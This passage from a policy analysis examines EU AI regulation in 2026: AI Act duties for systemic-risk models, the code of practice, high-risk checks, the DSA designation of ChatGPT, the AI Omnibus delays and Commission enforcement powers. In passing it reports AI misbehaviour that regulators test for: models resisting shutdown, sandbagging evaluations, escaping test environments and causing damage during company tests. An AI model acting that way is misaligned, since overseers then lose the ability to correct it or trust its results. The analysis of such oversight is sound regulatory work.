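The industrial half of von der Leyen's programme moved ahead in November. The EU's national leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for their first in-depth discussion of AI. There, von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", large AI computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion (Xinhua, November 2026, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*). At the end of the month, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI presented a blueprint that would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 and concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics (EUbusiness, November 2026, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*).

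The blueprint covers some of the same sectors as the initiatives promised for November, and both plans would give Europe more AI. The German ministry could be pleased with them, but neither would slow AI development.

The developments on pacing that Amodei singled out in his November essay came from his own company and from Washington. Anthropic had started work with its evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. He also welcomed a US agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Von der Leyen had offered Europe's support for the industry's efforts, but these steps did not depend on that support.

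### Proof for each product, or a limit on speed

The four positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Nobody who holds them wants AI development to stop. Amodei and the Commission both want companies to produce evidence of safety. Amodei defines pacing as allowing enough time to make a model safe and for outsiders to confirm it, which comes close to describing a strict safety test. A demanding test would also slow companies down. For example, if gathering the evidence for each new model took six months, no company could release one every six weeks.

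The answers differ on a company that passes every test and keeps accelerating. Suppose a developer's AI designs a new model each month, and each model has satisfactory evidence of safety when it is released. Under Regnier's condition, the Commission would have no reason to object. The German ministry might welcome this, provided the company was European. Amodei would still object, because he thinks that at such a speed people stop understanding what they are building, and that a test designed for the last model may miss what is new in the next. This is why his November principles include a speed limit as well as testing and auditing. Von der Leyen accepted his concern about self-improving models but did not say whether she would ever hold back one that had passed the tests.

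Which side is right depends mainly on how good the tests are. If evaluators can reliably detect dangerous behaviour before it does harm, proof of safety for each product is enough, and a separate limit on the pace of development would only delay useful technology. If their methods fall behind the models, a company could satisfy the rules with evidence that no longer shows much about safety. The summer's incidents support Amodei on this point, because the models did their damage during the companies' own tests, before the companies had to prove anything to customers.

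## What EU law makes companies demonstrate

The AI Act regulates models and systems, and none of its articles requires a company to show that its "services" are safe. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks and search engines. Depending on what it sells, a company may have to produce evidence about a model, a product for a sensitive use, or a website or app with a very large audience. These rules deal with different dangers and apply at different times. Only the rules for some products with sensitive uses require a company to wait for outside approval.

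### Which models face the strictest duties

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves, and a model that meets it today could fall below it in two years. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* contains the consolidated text of July 2026.

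The threshold of 10^25 training operations remained in the Act after the summer's amendments and will stay there unless the Commission changes it. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. If that happens, officials will have to spend time on models that are far behind the frontier.

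Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that its model will pass it. Companies reserve computing power well before they train a large model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate the total computing power they will use before the main training run begins. The notification must include the estimate and the method behind it. It does not have to include evidence of safety, since there may not be a model to test yet.

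The provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission puts the burden of evidence on the provider and suggests submitting test results or forecasts of them. But it does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon belongs in that class even if the company has trained it to refuse. This seems right, because users sometimes find ways around a refusal. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

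This procedure explicitly places a burden of proof on the company, much as Regnier's sentence does, but the company has to prove that its model does not belong in the strictest class. A company that accepts the classification, as a leading laboratory presumably would, never has to go through the procedure.

### What the Act itself requires

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluations. The AI Office sees this documentation only if it asks for it. The provider must also give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The looser rules for open-source releases do not cover models with systemic risk.

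Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
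- It must protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattacks to an adequate level.

Article 55 does not contain the word "safe" or set a level of risk above which a company may not sell its model. The duty to mitigate must mean more than a token effort, but a company and the Commission could easily disagree about how much more. Suppose tests show that a model can write working attack software, and the company's filter stops nine in ten requests for it. The company has reduced the risk, but no one could tell from the text of Article 55 whether it has reduced it enough.

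### The code of practice, step by step

The code of practice supplies much of the missing detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices".

#### The safety framework

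A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess and limit the systemic risks of its models. The framework must describe the levels of risk the company recognises, the safeguards it would need at each level and the people responsible. The company must finalise it no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

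In its framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. This is relevant to Amodei's call because the AI Office would get each signatory's own forecast of how fast the danger is growing. The code does not require the company to slow down if the forecast is alarming.

#### Finding and measuring the risks

For each model, the company must consider four of the Commission's examples of systemic risk, whatever other risks it finds: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. Loss of control covers models that resist shutdown and models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. The latter is close to what worried Amodei and von der Leyen in September.

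The company then tests the model. Its testers must try as hard as a likely attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, and they must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly during a test. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to catch unexpected behaviour. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Finally, the company estimates the likelihood and severity of each kind of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a single word such as "moderate".

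#### Deciding what is acceptable

The company may release the model only if it determines, using criteria from its own framework, that the risks are acceptable. For the four fixed risks, these criteria must be measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, for example, a company might set one tier at finding known flaws in ordinary software and the next at breaking into a well-defended network without human help.

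The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess it again.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that this method has the advantage of making a company decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. Otherwise, managers who had just spent heavily on training a model would be tempted to accept whatever it could do. But the code lets each company choose its own tiers, so two laboratories could reach opposite decisions from the same test result.

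#### The report on each model

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all test results that matter for the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials don't have to rely on examples the company picked. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

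A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, called these reports "basically system cards", the long reports that laboratories already publish about new models. The big difference is that the code prescribes what they contain. Amodei's admission that Anthropic chooses what to include therefore applies more to what the public reads than to what the AI Office reads. The public gets a summary without sensitive details, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

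The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. A company may deliver it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim version. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead but need not include the full test results.

#### Outside evaluation

Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators who are financially independent of the company test the model, and give them adequate access, time and resources. This is not required if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that the company has already assessed, for example because it is a smaller and less capable version. It is also not required if the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, the company must allow for the extra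 uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a great deal because, as the European Commission acknowledged in its 2025 guidelines, the field of outside evaluators was still developing and their methods might at first be inconsistent. A company that could find no evaluator for a rare specialism, such as nuclear weapons, could still release its model. Banning the release would be harsh on a company that had made a real effort to find one, but the exception means that the risks that are hardest to test may get the least outside scrutiny.

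After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators mainly test the model, whereas the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed would watch its training.

#### Security and incidents

The code also sets a minimum for protecting a model against theft. The company must plan for attacks by a team of about ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million, by disloyal staff, and by any other attackers it expects. Theft would undo many of the other precautions, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards.

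If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company must send a first report within a fixed time after it becomes aware of the model's role:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack by the model or the theft of the model itself;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights.

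The code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to file one. But a reporting rule produces evidence that a model was unsafe only after someone has been harmed.

### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list.

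CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the code. Anthropic said the frameworks the code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The code therefore probably changed less at Anthropic than at a company without such a policy. Anthropic also asked for flexibility, because the industry was still working out how to assess some risks.

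*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in the objectives of its safety chapter that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A legal presumption of compliance will come only with harmonised standards, the official European technical standards that companies can apply. Signing the code still helps companies, because the Commission may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine, and it expects to need less information from signatories.

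The guidelines suggest that non-signatories such as Meta do a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the code. Even companies that rejected the code are therefore measured against it. But they could argue that the Act requires only mitigation, and that they never agreed to the code's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk.

### A worked example: from training plan to release

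Suppose that a company in Toronto plans a language model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. It wants to train the model on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. For models of a common design, the guidelines offer this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The company calculates:

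6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The result is 3.6 times the threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, but even an estimate 30% lower would be about 2.5 × 10^25, so the company has no real doubt that the result is above the threshold.

It can check the figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time in seconds, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 104 days, again perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations in total.

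For a smaller model with 100 billion parameters, trained on the same text, the formula gives 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. The company would not have to notify the Commission yet, but it would have to keep track of the total. Later training to improve the model counts, and so does the computing the company uses to generate private training text with another AI, even for text it throws away. If these steps added 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the model would reach 1.05 × 10^25 and enter the systemic-risk class.

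A developer who trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, need not count the computing used to train the larger model. The small model could therefore gain many of the larger model's abilities and still stay below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model itself, but it would first have to notice the model.

Now suppose that the Toronto company goes ahead with the larger model, that it has signed the code and that it settles its training plan on 1 February 2027. Its calendar might look like this:

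- **15 February:** It notifies the Commission, on the last day allowed.
- **15 March:** It finalises its safety framework, and the AI Office receives a copy within five business days.
- **March to June:** It trains the model and runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance.
- **June to August:** It carries out the full risk assessment, brings in outside evaluators and decides whether the risks are acceptable.
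- **1 September:** It releases the model in the EU. By now it must have appointed a representative in the EU, prepared its documentation and published the summary of its training content. The Model Report is due.
- **22 September:** This is the latest date for the full report if the AI Office accepts a delay of 15 business days.

The Commission would know about this model for more than six months before its release. The AI Office also encourages informal contact during training, so its staff might learn a good deal about the model. But the company would not need their permission to release it. If the officials read the report in September and find the tests too weak, people across Europe may already have been using the model for three weeks. The officials could then require changes or take the model off the market, but the company would not have had to convince them before the release.

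### High-risk systems: a check before sale

The Act comes closer to Regnier's formula in its rules for high-risk systems. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a conformity assessment as "the process of demonstrating whether" such a system meets the requirements. These cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must complete the assessment before it sells the system. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

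Under the Act as adopted in 2024, however, a company may assess its own compliance for nearly all the sensitive uses on the Act's list, including hiring, education and credit scoring. It checks that its quality management and technical documentation meet the requirements, and that it developed the system as the documentation describes.

EU law requires an outside assessment in two main situations. The first involves biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. A provider may assess its own system only if it has applied the official standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to test and certify products. The second involves AI in products that already need outside certification under another EU law, as many medical devices do. The notified body then examines the AI as part of the product. If it refuses a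 certificate, the company cannot lawfully sell the product.

The firm in Lyon that builds Claude into a program for sorting job applications may carry out its own assessment of the program. It would have to examine, for example, whether the program ranks equally qualified men and women differently, and whether a recruiter can overrule it. Some of this would require information about Claude, which Article 53 obliges Anthropic to supply. The firm would not have to investigate whether Claude could help someone attack a power grid, which is Anthropic's responsibility under Article 55. The CE marking on the program would therefore reveal little about the dangers Amodei had in mind.

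The firm also had no such duty yet when Regnier spoke. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that the AI Omnibus had postponed these rules so that the necessary standards could be ready.

### Very large online services: risk assessments and audits

The DSA is the only law here that regulates services. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. On 31 August 2026, two weeks before Regnier's briefing, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated in this way, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU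 risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox the same day, bringing the number of services in this class to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI must now assess and mitigate the systemic risks of ChatGPT as a service. The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but with a different meaning. In the DSA, the term covers the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the risks as those of the service and its algorithms. A chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous diet advice clearly falls under the DSA, while a model that escapes from a test environment falls under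 the AI Act, if either law covers it.

Articles 34 and 37 of the DSA require the company, at least once a year, to assess its risks and pay an independent auditor to check whether it fulfils its duties. It must also assess its risks before it introduces a feature that is likely to affect them critically. If the auditor's opinion is negative, the company must explain how it will respond. Although the auditor examines a service that is already running, this is a stronger outside check than anything in the AI Act's text on general-purpose models, because the company cannot simply report that it found no auditor and carry on.

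None of this evidence existed for ChatGPT in September. The three services have four months to comply, so OpenAI's first duties begin around the turn of the year, and its first audit may not arrive until late 2027. Claude was not among the services designated that day, so Regnier's remark about services fits ChatGPT better than it fits the products of Anthropic, whose chief executive he was answering.

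The two laws also interact when a model is part of a very large service. Under Recital 118, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the AI Act, a company that manages a model's risks under the DSA is presumed to have met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI could perhaps avoid assessing the same risk of election misinformation twice. It could not sensibly rely on the recital for biological weapons or loss of control, which a search engine's risk assessment does not usually cover.

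### Proof, paperwork and permission

The rules differ most in what must exist before release and in who has to be satisfied:

| Product | Evidence before release | Who judges it before release | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Tests, risk assessment and documentation | The provider, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the code | No |
| Most high-risk systems | A completed conformity assessment | The provider | No |
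| Some biometric systems and many medical devices | A completed conformity assessment | A notified body | Yes |
| Very large online service | A risk assessment before critical new features | The company, with an auditor afterwards | No |

EU law lets a company release a general-purpose model without outside approval, however powerful the model is. The strictest procedure applies to products such as diagnostic scanners, which have a narrow purpose and fail in ways doctors understand fairly well. A practical reason is that a notified body can test a scanner against thousands of past cases with known answers, but no comparable set exists for testing whether a new model will try to escape human control. The result is still odd, because the products that could do the most damage don't need outside approval.

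The best argument that these duties amount to demonstrating safety is a comparison with how Europe treats other products. A toy manufacturer can usually test its own toys and add the CE marking without asking an official, yet most people would agree that it has to show its toys are safe. "Demonstrate" in this sense means having good evidence and being ready to produce it. The code of practice is demanding by that standard. The company sets its limits in advance, tests the model as an attacker would and leaves a margin for error. It then has to defend its decision in writing, with random samples and outsiders' reports that could weaken its case, and it can lose access to the market if that case is poor. Since no test can prove a general-purpose model harmless, a well-documented case that the risks are acceptable may be the most that any law could reasonably require.

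The best counterargument is that a demonstration has to convince someone other than the company. A toy manufacturer tests against standards that others have written, but an AI company that signs the code chooses its own tiers, judges its own results and may start selling before the AI Office has the full report. Outside evaluators help, but they do not decide whether the model goes on sale, and the company can go ahead without them if it cannot find any. The rule that the risks must be acceptable comes from the voluntary code. The Act itself requires a company to assess and mitigate risks, and a company could do both and still release a dangerous model.

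The second argument is better on Regnier's sentence, because no law requires anyone to check the proof before people use Claude or ChatGPT. The first argument is a good defence of the rules themselves, which require companies to look for dangers and record what they find. But that defence depends on the Commission reading those records and acting when a company's case is weak.

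## Whether the EU has relaxed its safety standards

The AI Omnibus is a law that simplified the AI Act and postponed parts of it. BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, wrote in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) that until December 2027, companies that use AI to pick job applicants, score borrowers or price insurance "will not have to prove that their systems are safe". Eleven weeks later, Regnier told reporters that companies have to prove their services safe. Whether the two statements contradict each other depends on the product.

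### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the law in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. The Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

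The main dates changed as follows:

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
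| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

For some systems, the delay will be much longer than the table shows. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that is already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The AI Act had this exemption from the start, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off date along with the deadline. The Omnibus also clarified that once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling identical units without certification.

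If the firm in Lyon releases its program for sorting job applications in November 2027, it never has to put the program through the high-risk checks unless the design changes. If it waits until January 2028, it must complete the checks before the first sale. Software changes often, so many programs would probably lose the exemption within a few years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

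#### Lighter duties

The legislators also reduced some companies' obligations. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

"Small mid-caps" got more relief. These are companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover under €150 million, according to *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now. Small mid-caps may now submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems, and their maximum fines are lower. For most breaches, the Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the cap is now the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover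 of €100 million risks at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The change does not apply to fines for prohibited practices.

Another change affects providers that exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules. A provider whose system is used in a sensitive area may do this if it decides that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring these providers to enter their systems in a public EU database, but the legislators kept the requirement and shortened the entry. EDRi objected that providers no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. Journalists and researchers will therefore find it harder to spot a company that has wrongly exempted itself. Henning (2026) reported in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that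 the Commission will set up the database only in the second half of 2027.

Machinery is now almost entirely outside the AI Act's high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028, and these must provide a consistent level of protection. According to EDRi, pressure from the German government helped bring about this loosening of the rules for industrial AI, before that government rejected a halt to AI development in September. EDRi fears that machinery law, which deals mainly with physical safety, will not cover problems such as software that monitors workers or sets their pace. The worry is reasonable because the amended law describes the new requirements as health and safety requirements, although they could cover some of these problems.

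#### New prohibitions and unchanged rules

The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area by prohibiting AI systems built to create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. BEUC called the ban an overdue response to the scandal over Grok, the xAI tool with which users of the social network X had generated thousands of sexualised images of women and children. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company that sells an image generator therefore needs evidence that its filters work, which is close to what Regnier described.

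The legislators did not amend Articles 51 to 55, the rules for general-purpose models, as Constantin pointed out on the day of Amodei's post. The Commission lost the power to approve codes of practice through a formal legal act, but providers can still rely on a code that it has assessed as adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date also remained 2 August 2026.

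### More time, or less protection

The Commission argues that its safety standards are unchanged and that companies need more time to meet them. Euronews reported in November 2025 that the Commission attributed the delay to slow implementation by member states and to companies' need for time to adapt to complex rules. According to the recitals, the technical standards were also late. These documents turn general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, into tests that an engineer can carry out. Many countries had also not yet set up the authorities to supervise companies. The legislators wrote that they were making compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". Virkkunen said in May that the changes would help streamline implementation, according to ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market*.

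This argument has some merit. Without standards, the firm in Lyon would have had to guess how much its program's scores for men and women were allowed to differ. Another company might have guessed differently, and in some countries nobody would have been ready to check either company. Europeans therefore lost less protection in August 2026 than the Act was meant to provide.

A company does not need a European standard to keep records of what its system does, or to make sure that a recruiter can overrule it. The legislators could have let these simpler requirements begin on time and postponed only those that depended on standards, but they postponed the requirements for high-risk systems together.

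EDRi argued that a delay "is not a neutral administrative choice", because people lack the promised safeguards for as long as it lasts. It also warned that companies now have a reason to launch their systems before the new deadline and so avoid the full requirements. In its view, the EU should have dealt with the late standards through timely guidance and better-resourced authorities. This is a fair criticism of the Commission, because the recitals list late guidance and late "common specifications" among the causes of the delay, and the Commission is responsible for producing both. Job applicants and borrowers are among the people most affected.

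Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others also signed, asked the EU institutions to reject the Omnibus on both procedural and substantive grounds. BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) predicted that the digital environment would become less safe for consumers, although it acknowledged that negotiators had blocked the most harmful proposals. More than a third of the MEPs who took part in the vote opposed the law or abstained, though some of them may have wanted more relief for companies.

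Existing EU law still protects people during the delay, though critics sometimes write as though nothing does. An employer may not reject women because they are women, whether a manager or a program makes the decision, and medical devices that contain AI still need certification under medical law. The delay mostly postpones the duty to look for problems in advance. A critic quoted by Euronews gave the example of a person who is refused a loan because of a biased model and never finds out. The refusal may well be illegal today, but the borrower has little chance of proving it unless somebody has tested the model.

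The Commission's claim is also too strong because some of the reductions are permanent. Even after every new date has passed, mid-sized companies will face lower maximum fines, and the public register will contain less information than the 2024 Act required. These reductions are modest, but the delay in standards does not explain them. Still, the National Law Review is right to warn companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation.

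### Industry wanted more

Technology companies complained that the relief was too small. Euronews reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Uber, welcomed the proposed delay in November 2025 but called for "bolder" and "clearer" action. CCIA wanted the EU to raise the "outdated" computing threshold for models with systemic risk, which would have freed some developers from the strictest duties, but legislators did not raise it.

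*Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe*, a January 2026 position paper from CCIA Europe, accepted the new dates for high-risk systems but asked for them to be fixed. The Commission had proposed them only as final deadlines. If it decided that the standards and other support were ready sooner, the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after its decision and to AI inside products after twelve. CCIA Europe argued that companies could not plan around a moving date, and the legislators agreed. Fixed dates are easier for companies, but they weaken the official reason for the delay, because companies will have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early that year.

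The group did less well on labelling. It asked for a 12-month grace period for all generative systems, new and existing, and a longer postponement for text, because reliable ways of marking text did not yet exist. The Commission had proposed six months for existing systems only, and the legislators cut this to four months. The technical objection is serious, since anyone can retype or reword a marked text, but it is less convincing for images and video, where a false picture can do a lot of harm.

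CCIA Europe and EDRi agreed that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its AI is. CCIA Europe concluded that the simpler rules for smaller firms should apply to all companies, while EDRi concluded that they should not have been extended to mid-sized firms. EDRi's conclusion fits the premise better if the purpose of the law is to prevent harm, because a program that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants does the same damage whatever the size of the company that made it.

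### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

The Omnibus concerns what companies must do before anyone is hurt. The Commission has also dropped a plan to make it easier for people to claim compensation afterwards. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have changed national rules on fault-based claims. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.

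The directive would have helped claimants by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing harm. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault led to what the system did. Claimants would normally still have had to prove the fault and show that the system's output caused the damage, but they would not have had to explain what happened inside a model that even its developers may not fully understand.

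The proposal never became law, so its withdrawal took away no existing right, but it left a gap whose size depends on the kind of harm. A patient injured by a faulty AI scanner will be able to use the EU's new Product Liability Directive if the scanner was placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and does not require proof of fault. It also lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect in some cases. In September, it did not yet cover any products.

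The Product Liability Directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination, so a woman whom a biased program rejects for a job gets nothing under it. She can rely on equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts are hard to obtain. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a business whose computers an AI agent breaks into would have to sue under national law and, in general, prove that the developer was at fault.

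The postponement makes some of these claims harder. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Claimants cannot rely on a breach of the high-risk rules until those rules apply. Regnier said that companies have to prove their services safe, but in court the injured person still bears most of the burden of proof.

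### Which products the claim fitted on 14 September

Regnier was answering a question about the most advanced models, and the EU had not relaxed its standards for those. The duties on systemic risk had not changed since August 2025, although industry had asked for a higher threshold. The Omnibus did not amend the Digital Services Act either, so the rules for very large services such as ChatGPT stayed the same.

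The one-year delay for AI inside medical devices and toys had not yet changed anything in practice, because the original rules would not have applied until August 2027. New image and text generators had to mark their output from 2 August, while those already on sale had until December. The ban on sexual images without consent made the law stricter than the 2024 Act, but it also would not apply until December.

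The claim was false for stand-alone high-risk systems. On 14 September, a company could put a new program for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers on the European market without demonstrating that the program met the Act's requirements. Without the Omnibus, companies would have been required to demonstrate this for the previous six weeks.

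## Whether the Commission can check the proof

A company can leave a test that went badly out of its Model Report, and the AI Office can detect this only if it can check information beyond what the report contains. The law has allowed it to do so since 2 August 2026, but it is less certain that the office has enough staff, or enough influence over American companies, to use its powers well.

### The powers, from a letter to a recall

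*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, the AI Office discusses a provider's safety practices with the provider. The office had held them for a year before August, and it may use its formal powers where they are not enough.

#### Requesting documents

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. A company may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they write. The power is especially useful against a company such as Meta, which did not sign the code of practice and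 so never promised to send Model Reports.

Officials still have to know what evidence to ask for. Employees can now report worrying test results to them through a confidential whistleblower tool, one of several channels that the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced in August. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

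#### Evaluating the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting the board of national representatives that advises on the Act. It can do this if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the Act's body of independent experts. It does not have to suspect a breach to investigate a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may also appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (the connection other software uses to reach it) or by other means, including the source code.

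The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedural details. Access may extend to the model's weights (its trained parameters), the machines that host it, and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, since the company could otherwise learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

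When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. A provider may object to an expert but has no veto. Checking for such ties is sensible, but many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have probably worked for the companies that make them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) already described the pool of qualified independent evaluators as very thin.

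Amodei's scheme is voluntary, but the AI Office can use these powers without the company's consent. However, the Office has to decide to investigate first, while an embedded evaluator may notice a problem nobody was looking for.

#### Ordering changes

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to fulfil its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. The Commission can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

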